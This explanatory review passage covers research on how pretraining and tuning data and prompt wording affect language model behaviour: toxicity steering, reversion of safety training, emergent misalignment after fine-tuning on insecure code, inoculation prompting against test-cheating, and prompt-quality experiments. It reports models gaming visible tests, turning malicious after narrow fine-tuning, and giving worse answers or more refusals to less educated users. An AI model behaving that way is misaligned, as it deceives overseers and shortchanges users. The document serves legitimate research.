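A value near 1 means that changing this feature also changes another. In a toy network with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, features rare in the training data overlapped most with others, and the overlap dropped sharply as the network trained on more examples of them. If toxicity is rare in the training text, pushing a model away from it may therefore damage something unrelated.

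The larger models fitted this account. Probes detected toxic text slightly but significantly better in the model trained on 25% forum text than in the one trained on none. Without steering, models trained on more forum text were more toxic, as expected. But when the researchers steered the models' internal states away from toxicity, those trained on a moderate share of forum text became less toxic than the model trained only on clean text. Toxicity in the steered models rose again when the share of forum text was too high. The steered models kept more of their general ability than models corrected with supervised tuning or DPO.

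This could also explain why the models with bad behaviour added throughout pretraining improved so much with tuning. Without the later correction, though, adding bad text just makes the model worse. Toxicity is also unusually easy to recognise from the wording alone, whereas a plausible wrong answer about medicine looks much like a right one. It is therefore unclear whether adding such wrong answers would help a model tell the two apart.

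### The elasticity theorem

Researchers have long suspected that further training hides old behaviour more than it removes it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that extra training on selected text made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, though some prompts still led to toxic output. The paper asks whether a model can ever fully forget toxic pretraining data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies as evidence that behaviour from pretraining is harder for tuning to remove than the reverse.

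Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offered a mathematical reason. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues later did. The model compresses three datasets together: a large one, $D_1$, standing for pretraining; a smaller one, $D_2$, standing for tuning; and a still smaller one, $D_3$, standing for later fine-tuning. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be suitably scaled measures of how well it compresses the first two. As $D_3$ grows, the theorem gives

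$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as tuning, a little further training would disturb what the model learned in tuning roughly a thousand times as much as what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the stiffer spring less, and the larger dataset acts as the stiffer spring. They call the resulting tendency to return to pretraining behaviour "elasticity".

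The proof assumes a vocabulary of only two tokens, which simplifies the mathematics without much loss. It also assumes that the model learns the possible responses perfectly up to some length and learns nothing beyond it, and that this length is greater for larger models. Finally, it assumes that the frequencies of responses within each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues consider this last assumption the main theoretical weakness, because nobody has established the real distribution.

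A bigger problem with applying the theorem is that it doesn't account for the order of training. It sets each token's probability to the average of its probabilities in the three datasets, weighted by dataset size. Suppose the pretraining set is 137 times as large as the tuning set, which is about the ratio between pretraining and supervised tuning in the models of Tice and colleagues. If questions follow a question 60% of the time in pretraining and never in tuning, the average is 59.6%, so the model would have learned almost nothing from tuning. Real tuned models rarely answer with more questions, because tuning comes last and a chat template marks where the answer begins. The theorem may describe a real tendency, but it doesn't describe how a tuned model behaves before it springs back.

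### How quickly old behaviour returns

Ji and colleagues also tested on real models whether base models resist tuning. They saved three successive checkpoints during supervised training and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in the closest case). The loss also depends on how predictable each checkpoint's answers are, so a lower loss is only indirect evidence that a model is easier to move back toward its earlier behavior.

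They tested return more directly by tuning models first on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models tuned on more good examples started the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster and could end up worse than those of models tuned on fewer. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. It was steeper in larger models and those with more pretraining data.

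Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give an account that involves no pull from the pretraining data as such. Let $S$ be the probability that a model gives a good answer. In the simplest version of their analysis, each step of supervised training changes $S$ in proportion to

$$S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{-S\sum_i (p^+_i)^2 + (1-S)\sum_i (p^-_i)^2}_{\text{rebound}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (p^+_i - p^-_i)\,q_i}_{\text{drive}}\Big].$$

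Here $p^+_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at some position when the answer turns out good, $p^-_i$ is the same probability when the answer turns out bad, and $q_i$ is how often that token appears in the training data. The drive is the effect of the new data, while the rebound depends only on the model's current probabilities.

Suppose good answers can begin in two equally likely ways, and bad answers in two other equally likely ways. Each sum of squares is then 0.5. At $S = 0.9$ the rebound term is $-0.45 + 0.05 = -0.40$, which pulls the model toward bad answers. At $S = 0.1$ it is $+0.40$, which pulls the model toward good ones. If every good answer begins with the same phrase, the sum for good answers becomes 1 and the pull at $S = 0.9$ grows to $-0.85$. So the analysis predicts that a bad model is as easy to reverse as a good one, and that narrow training data makes the result less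 stable.

Experiments on models of 2 to 8 billion parameters agreed with both predictions. Safety training wore off quickly when the models were trained on unsafe examples, however long the safety training had lasted. Models that had become malicious through training returned to normal after a few training steps on harmless data. Safety also wore off faster when all the refusals had followed one template than when they varied in wording and style, even if the later training data had nothing to do with safety. These results affect how to interpret elasticity, because if good and bad behaviour both disappear quickly, a fast return to earlier behaviour doesn't show that the pretraining data has an especially strong influence on the model.

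Huang and colleagues also found good evidence that old patterns remain in a model after they disappear from its answers. They trained models toward a behaviour, reversed it until the score was back near its original level, and then trained toward the behaviour again. Models that had trained longer in the first round relearned the behaviour faster, although all had about the same score when the last round began. The effect appeared with both good and bad behaviour, so a model that answers normally may still be only a few training steps from giving malicious answers.

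But old behaviour doesn't always return when training continues. Tice and colleagues trained their tuned models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programs. The rates of bad choices stayed close to where tuning had left them, although the elasticity theorem suggests they should have moved back toward those of the base models. These models had far more tuning than those in the rebound experiments, which may have made the result more stable. The rebound experiments also used only supervised training, so they don't show how models behave after full RLHF.

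There is strong evidence that a model easily reverts to its pre-tuning behaviour when the new training data opposes the tuned behaviour, but the evidence is mixed when the new data is harmless. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own documents can't assume that the chatbot will stay as careful, but it needn't expect the chatbot to turn back into a base model.

### Emergent misalignment and how to prevent it

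Further training can also bring out behaviour that the new data doesn't contain. The insecure-code experiments behind the persona account come from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. When the users in the training examples instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the malicious answers almost disappeared.

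Training on 6,000 pieces of code could hardly teach a model a whole malicious character, so it probably strengthened one the model had already learned. The increased activity of the toxic persona feature fits this explanation. Emergent misalignment is evidence that old patterns remain and that training can bring them back, but it doesn't show that they influenced GPT-4o's ordinary answers before this training.

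Adding examples of good behaviour to pretraining made bad choices rare, but it didn't make the model resistant to later training on bad advice. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became misaligned, including the one pretrained with the added examples, and none consistently did better than the others. One told a hypothetical ruler of the world to impose total censorship.

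The classroom examples suggest a remedy called inoculation prompting. If training data contains a bad behaviour that developers can't easily remove, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for it, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on programs that cheat by passing only the visible tests. The training prompts asked for such programs, and the models then cheated less when the request was absent. Tice and colleagues count this method and steering among the best current defences against emergent misalignment.

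Two mechanisms could explain it. One is the persona account, in which bad behaviour on request is little evidence of a bad character. The other is that an instruction to give a bad answer already makes that answer likely, which leaves less for the parameters to learn. In supervised training, the push on a token's score is the difference between its target probability and the model's current one. If the model gives a flawed line a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1.

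The model still trains on the bad examples and learns to produce them when instructed to. Inoculation keeps the behaviour out of ordinary answers, but a user who writes something close to the training instruction may still trigger it.

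## Prompt experiments: how the wording changes the quality of the answer

When researchers vary only the prompt, worse prompts usually get worse answers. Base models partly imitate the prompt's flaws. Tuned models rarely copy its spelling or grammar mistakes, and much of their loss of quality seems to come from misinterpreting the request.

### Four explanations for a worse answer

If a careless prompt gets a worse answer than a careful one, the model may be imitating the prompt's quality, as the mixture account predicts. It may instead be giving the crude or simple answer the user seems to want, or it may have misunderstood an unclear request. The wording may also have no effect, if people who write careless prompts tend to bring harder tasks.

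| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Flaws elsewhere in the prompt lower quality even when the request itself is clear |
| Obedience | An explicit request for a good answer restores the quality |
| Misunderstanding | A clear restatement of the request restores the quality, even if the flaws stay in the prompt |
| Harder tasks | The gap disappears when every style of prompt poses the same tasks |

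None of these tests is conclusive alone. An explicit request for a good answer might also work through imitation, because careful writers are more likely to make such requests.

### Buggy examples before a clear task

Code is a good place to start because tests show whether a program works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced Codex, tested whether bugs in a prompt lead to bugs in the answer. OpenAI had fine-tuned Codex on Python code but had not used instruction tuning or RLHF, so it behaved as a base model.

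Most of the prompts contained three solved problems, followed by a new one. The three solutions were either all correct or all subtly wrong. The researchers wrote the wrong ones to resemble common mistakes, such as a count that is off by one. One faulty function was supposed to list the planets between two given planets, but it worked only if the first was closer to the Sun. For comparison, some prompts had no solved problems.

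Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained buggy solutions than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding a comment with the instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped a little but didn't close the gap. Codex also wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained no example solutions.

The new problems and their descriptions were the same in every version, so neither harder tasks nor unclear requests can explain the result. The weak effect of the comment is only slight evidence against obedience, because a model without instruction tuning often ignores instructions anyway. Imitation fits the results best. The researchers also considered whether the buggy examples confused the model because they were so unlike its training data. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the GitHub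 code Codex learned from contains plenty of similar mistakes.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse in some way, classifies the result as unwanted imitation. Larger models still wrote correct code more often than smaller ones after buggy examples, but their advantage was smaller than after clean examples. In the training data, buggy code tends to precede more buggy code, so a model that detects the bugs and adds its own predicts the text better. Improvement at the pretraining task can therefore widen the gap between a base model's ability and its actual output.

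### One wrong operator in unfinished code

In the Codex experiment, the flaws were in earlier, separate programs. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put a flaw in the function the model had to finish. They made 1,896 unfinished functions by taking correct solutions, reversing one operator (changing a plus to a minus, for example), and cutting off the code at a later line. The models, from the CodeGen and InCoder families, were trained on large collections of code but had no instruction tuning or RLHF.

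| Model | Passed, correct start | Passed, start with one bug | Passed, no code to start from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| CodeGen 2B | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| InCoder 1B | 41.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| InCoder 6B | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

A single wrong operator made the models do worse than they did with no code at all. Results were similar on real mistakes from programming contests, where CodeGen 2B fell from 37.8% to 4.3%.

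When Dinh and colleagues read CodeGen 2B's failures, they found that in 90% of instances the model carried on as if the bug weren't there and wrote the ending that would have suited the correct code. A model imitating a careless programmer would have changed its ending and added mistakes of its own, so most of these failures were not imitation.

The researchers kept only bugs that broke the original ending, so a model that ignores the bug is also guaranteed to fail. And the buggy version is a harder task. If a function subtracts each deposit from a bank balance instead of adding it, the rest of the function has to compensate for the error. CodeGen sometimes managed this. In one case, the researchers had changed a "not equal" sign to an "equal" sign, and CodeGen reached the result by a different route.

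One of the remedies suggests that language models can detect such bugs even when they don't act on them. The method looks for tokens to which a model assigns a much lower probability than its top choice, treats the line with the largest difference as suspicious, and has a second model rewrite that line before the first model continues. With this method, CodeGen 2B passed 24.9% of the tests after a buggy start. On correct code, its pass rate fell slightly, from 54.9% to 49.6%, because the method sometimes rewrote lines that were fine.

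### Old bugs that tuned models reproduce

Neither of these experiments used a tuned model. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) included several tuned models in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used 546 real bugs, since corrected, from open-source Java projects. For each bug, they gave the model the code up to the buggy line and had it continue. They then compared the first line it wrote with both the buggy line and the corrected one. They also had the models complete ordinary lines from the same projects.

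| Model | Exact copy of the old bug | Exact copy of the correction | Exact match on ordinary lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 27.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 22.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4 | 10.8% | 12.3% | 29.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |
| StarCoder2-15B (base model) | 5.0% | 5.7% | 15.6% |

The seven main models produced on average 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, including completions that only resembled the correct or buggy version. Choosing the most typical of several completions didn't change this balance much.

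The prompt stopped just before the bug, so the models had no bad example to imitate. The exact copies suggest that the models remembered the old code. When the line GPT-4o wrote was closer to the bug than to the correction, it was identical to the bug 83% of the time. On a newer set of bugs, from late 2021 to 2023, its share of exact copies fell to 6.2% for bugs and 11.2% for corrections, as expected if memory plays a large part.

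The even split between correct and buggy lines is harder to interpret. A bug and its correction often differ by a single variable name, so any sensible line will resemble both. The researchers compared text and did not run the programs, so they could not credit a correct line that was worded differently. They also tested only places where a human programmer had made a mistake, which are harder than ordinary lines. The exact copies are stronger evidence, because they show that specific mistakes from the training data survive tuning and that an ordinary prompt can make the model repeat them.

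These code studies are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The newest model tested, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025. None of the experiments let a model run its own code before answering, which could catch many of these bugs.

### Requests in non-native English

Many people write prompts in a second language. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested which features of non-native English affect the answer. They collected real requests for help with writing, editing or translation that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots. Another language model then translated each request into English at several levels of skill. One low-level version begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

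The researchers used five measures from a standard scheme for grading learners' essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar (which the scheme calls language use) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout). Each measure runs from 1 to 4. They sent 5,000 of the translated requests to 34 tuned open models, several of them from 2026, and examined how the answers were written and how well they did what the user wanted.

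The models made about as few spelling and grammar errors when answering badly spelled or ungrammatical requests as when answering well-written ones. But in a separate test of three other models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, requests with thin content, weak organisation or limited vocabulary got answers that scored lower for writing skill.

This mixed result fits neither simple imitation nor a complete separation between user and assistant. If the model treated the request and the answer as the work of one person, spelling mistakes should carry over too, since they are among the clearest signs of a careless writer. Tuned models have apparently learned that the user's spelling doesn't predict the assistant's. They still adjust to the user in other ways. This can help, because someone who writes in simple words may find an answer in simple words easier to read. It is less helpful when the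 user asks for an email to an employer, because the email then has the same limited vocabulary.

The overall quality of the answers also rose with the quality of the request. For each one-point improvement in one measure of the request, the answer scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. The analysis left out one of the five measures, organisation, because it overlapped too much with the others. If the effects of the other four add up, a request at the highest level on all of them would get an answer about 0.8 to 1.4 points better than one at the lowest level.

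The prompt's content and mechanics had the largest effects on the quality of the answer. The answers did not reproduce the prompt's spelling mistakes, so poor spelling must have lowered quality in some other way. The simplest explanation is that it made the request harder to understand. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that content and mechanics affect how clear a request is, while richer vocabulary and better grammar add little once the meaning is clear.

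An even simpler explanation for the effect of content is that answers may have lost points for missing details that the user's version had left vague. The translating model had instructions to make the ideas in poor-content requests vague and underdeveloped, but the model that graded the answers saw a clean translation of the original request. Human readers found that the translations kept most of the original meaning, rating them 4.13 out of 5 on average, but some details could still have been lost.

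To reduce this problem, the researchers compared pairs of real requests with similar meanings, translated at different levels. Requests with better content, vocabulary and mechanics again tended to get better answers, while organisation made almost no difference and better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. The effects also varied by task, and in fiction writing, requests with richer vocabulary tended to get lower-quality answers.

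All of these differences depend on automatic grading, and the quality grades correlated moderately (0.55) with those of human graders. The poor English came from a language model instructed to write badly, not from learners. The direction of the main effect is fairly convincing because it held across many models and most tasks, but the exact sizes are uncertain.

### Misspelled instructions

A narrower experiment better separates misunderstanding from the other explanations. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) put errors only in the instruction to translate, for example "Tranzlate dhiss from". The text to translate and the names of the two languages were unchanged, so the task was equally hard each time. The study tested six tuned models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three language pairs.

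For each kind of error, they measured the correlation between translation scores and the altered instruction's similarity to the original. A correlation near 1 means that scores fell steadily as the errors increased.

| Kind of error in the instruction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Random letters replaced | 0.77 |
| Spelling by sound | 0.75 |
| Casual phrasing with misspellings | 0.65 |
| Common misspellings | 0.49 |
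| Casual phrasing | 0.44 |
| Simplified or awkward phrasing | 0.18 |

Spelling mattered much more than phrasing. One of the four instructions even worked better when the researchers rewrote it in a learner's simpler phrases.

When Schmidtová and colleagues read the outputs, they found that a given model's translation of a sentence stayed much the same whatever errors the prompt contained. Scores usually fell because the models repeated the source sentence, explained their choice of words, tried to correct the instruction, or translated into the wrong language. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

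The models mostly translated as well as before but were less sure what the user wanted. This supports the explanation that they misunderstood the instruction, since a model imitating a careless writer should have translated carelessly. Even when random letters had made the instruction unreadable to a person, the models often worked out the task from the language names and the sentence that followed. Sometimes they treated the instruction as a cipher to solve.

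The choice of instruction affected the scores more than most realistic errors did. The instruction that worked best with one model could be the worst for another, so a user with perfect English can still get worse answers by choosing an unsuitable prompt. Shorter instructions were more robust, perhaps because they leave less room for confusion.

### Poor requests in the tuning data

The tuning data could also teach models to give worse answers to poor requests. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade the requests and answers in two public instruction-tuning collections, the Tülu 3 set and SmolTalk, each with about a million examples. The model rated more than 80% of the requests in each collection good or excellent and about 10% poor or very poor, usually because they were unclear or lacked context.

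In examples with a single request and answer, clearer requests had noticeably better answers. A model trained on these examples could learn this connection, which would also be imitation, but of the tuning examples instead of the web. In longer conversations, however, the answers were usually good even if the request was poor, because later messages clarified what the user wanted.

The study describes the data but doesn't test what a model learns from the connection between request quality and answer quality. Unclear requests might have poor answers because nobody could answer them well. Still, the finding suggests a drawback to one common way of improving tuning data. Djuhera and colleagues built a smaller collection by starting with examples in which both the request and the answer were excellent. A model trained only on such examples never sees a good answer to a bad request, which it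 would need to see to learn to answer careless requests well.

Observational data can also mislead in the other direction, making wording seem to matter when it doesn't. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looked for features of prompts that go with highly rated answers, using 10,000 prompts, each with answers from four models and ratings from GPT-4. Prompts with more varied vocabulary tended to have higher-rated answers (a correlation of 0.26).

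But short prompts repeat fewer words, so they score higher on this measure, and they also tended to get higher ratings. With length taken into account, the correlation fell to 0.02. In a second dataset, with human ratings, it fell from 0.15 to −0.02. Other features, such as many numbers in the prompt, were still associated with lower ratings after the correction. That may be because such prompts pose harder problems, so experiments that reword the same task are more informative.

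### Users who seem less educated

A model can also learn about the user from what the user says. Some experiments place a user's self-introduction before a question and vary only the introduction. The question is clear and stays the same, so a harder task or an unclear request can't explain a drop in quality.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2022) found that large models were more likely to endorse common misconceptions when the user appeared to have little education. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three leading models of the time on questions about facts and misconceptions, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The models answered less accurately and refused more often when the user was less educated, had weaker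 English or came from outside the United States.

The question itself contains no mistakes to copy, so simple imitation is not the obvious explanation. A model might instead predict the answer such a person would usually hear, or what they already believe, and supply that. This would be a form of sycophancy, which human raters can reward. The refusals need another explanation, because refusing neither copies the user's style nor repeats a common misconception. A model may treat some users as less able to handle information, which would be a response to the user rather than to the wording.

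These experiments also bear on the results with non-native English, because errors in a prompt can reveal something about the user as well as make the request harder to read. An answer might get worse because the model has inferred the writer's background, even if it interpreted the request correctly. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare two versions of the same request: a clear one with an introduction that mentions weak English, and a misspelled one from a user who says they are a native speaker typing in a hurry.

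### Asking for an expert or a good answer

A popular piece of advice is to tell the model that it is an expert. This makes sense for a base model because text attributed to an expert is more likely to come from a careful writer, so the attribution should make careful continuations more likely.

How much the claim helps depends on how reliable such claims are in the training data and how probable a careful writer already was. If careful writers make the claim twice as often as careless ones, it doubles the odds that the writer is careful. If the two kinds of writer were equally likely before, the probability of a careful one rises from 50% to 67%. If tuning has already raised that probability to 99%, the claim raises it only to 99.5%. A claim that noticeably improves a base model's answers should therefore do little for a tuned model.

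Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, added 162 roles, including many kinds of expert, to prompts for four families of tuned models. The roles did not improve overall accuracy on 2,410 factual questions compared with prompts that had no role. The questions had fixed answers, so a role may still improve tone or the choice of detail.

Asking directly for correct work also has limits. The comment in the Codex prompts asked for correct code, but it also confirmed that the code above it might contain bugs, so it was mixed evidence about the writer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* suggested labelling the training data by quality and then asking for the "high quality" label, as a more reliable signal. Korbak and colleagues later tested this idea with markers for good and bad text. Such a marker is stronger evidence than a claim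 to be an expert, which anyone on the web can make, because the developer attaches the marker to text that has passed a check.

Instructions help more when they specify what a good answer should contain. "Give only the translation" adds a requirement that the request may have left unclear, while "you are a world-class translator" mostly doesn't. By this reasoning, the best way to improve a prompt for a tuned model is usually to add missing information rather than praise.

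### Obeying a request for a bad answer

Instructions can also make a tuned model's answers worse. OpenAI tested InstructGPT for toxic language using RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from the web, some of which tend to lead to toxic text. The models continued these openings with an instruction to be respectful, with no instruction, or with an instruction to be toxic.

| Instruction | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
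|---|---|
| Be respectful | Less toxic |
| None | About equally toxic |
| Be toxic | Much more toxic |

An automatic scorer produced these results. Human raters also judged the outputs written with and without the instruction to be respectful, and their judgments agreed with the scorer's.

The middle row shows how much the benefit of RLHF depends on the prompt. These prompts gave no instruction, only the opening of a text, and InstructGPT continued them about as toxically as the base model did. RLHF had taught the model to follow instructions and had made its answers to ordinary requests much better, but it brought no measurable improvement here, where there was no instruction to follow.

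When prompts included instructions, tuning amplified their effect in both directions. The tuned model was obeying the instructions, though obedience can look like imitation when a prompt is written in an unpleasant style and also asks for unpleasant text. Tuning should weaken imitation of a bad writer, but the tuned model responded more strongly than the base model. The result also fits the training, during which labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user.

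The version with instruction tuning alone was the least toxic of the three, but raters liked its continuations least and thought they fit the openings least well. OpenAI suspected that this model was writing very short or broken text.

Following instructions can also lower accuracy. InstructGPT sometimes accepted a false premise in a question, as it did when asked about eating socks after meditating. OpenAI suspected that few prompts in the training data had contained false premises, so the model had few examples from which to learn to reject them. Even a clear, well-written question about why something is true may therefore get a fluent explanation of something false.

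These results are from a 2022 model. Developers have since trained models to refuse many harmful requests, so a current assistant would probably respond differently to an instruction to be toxic. But obedience is still a problem when what the user wants would make the answer worse, and developers can't remove obedience completely without making the model less useful.

### Missing chat formatting and poor examples

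The sentence openings had no request in them. A prompt can also lack the chat markers, which are one of the main signs that a helpful answer should follow. When Marks and colleagues requested a poem from Claude Opus 4.6 but left out the markers, the model wrote programming-notebook data. That output is little evidence of how well the model can write the poem.

Software normally adds the markers, so people using a chatbot's website never leave them out. Developers who run open models themselves are more likely to leave them out. In research, a test that sends plain text to a tuned model may measure something quite different from the assistant that users see.

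Examples in a prompt can help or harm the answer because they show the model what to produce. Codex wrote more bugs when its prompt included three buggy solutions. In the URIAL experiments, the base model Mistral-7B did much worse when the example answers came from unrelated questions. A tuned model's tendency to follow instructions adds to this effect. Users who supply examples usually want the answer to resemble them, so a model that copies a poor example may be following instructions correctly.

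The position of the examples should matter too. Bad answers that appear as the assistant's own earlier replies are direct evidence about the writer whose text the model is continuing. Bad answers that the user pastes into a message for comment provide little evidence about the assistant, because the chat template marks them as the user's text. The mixture account therefore predicts that bad answers lower quality more when they appear as the assistant's replies, and researchers could test this by moving the same answers from one position to the other.

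### Long conversations

In a long conversation, the assistant's earlier replies become part of the prompt. A mistake in one reply can affect later replies, even if the user writes clearly throughout.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete requests into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one per message. By the end, the model had all the information. Across six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the complete request at once. The tasks were the same, so difficulty can't explain the drop. Performance fell only slightly when the model received all the pieces in one message, so the split wording wasn't the main problem either.

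The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too soon, and then rely on it even after the user had supplied the correct details. The problem begins as misunderstanding, because an incomplete request is unclear, and may continue as imitation, because the model's later replies follow from its own flawed draft. The models had not lost much ability, since their best attempts were still fairly good, but their results varied much more from one attempt to the next.

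This seems to conflict with the longer conversations that Djuhera and colleagues examined, where later messages made up for poor requests. Those conversations came from tuning collections whose developers had filtered them for quality, so they show how a conversation goes when clarification works. In the simulated conversations, users revealed details whether or not the model had asked, and the model had to notice that its earlier guess was wrong. Zhou and colleagues, who tested only first replies, point out that even when clarification succeeds, someone whose first answer is worse has to send more messages to get the same result.

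A user can often avoid the problem by starting a new conversation and putting everything the model needs in a single message. This removes the faulty drafts from the prompt and makes the request clearer. Because both change at once, an improvement doesn't show whether the model had been imitating its earlier mistakes or misunderstanding the request. A better test would keep the complete final request and change only the assistant's earlier replies, replacing the flawed drafts with neutral ones. How far tuned models drifted from the Assistant persona depended mostly on the latest message, which suggests that a clear final request can undo some of the effect of flawed drafts, but that result concerned the model's character rather than the accuracy of its work.
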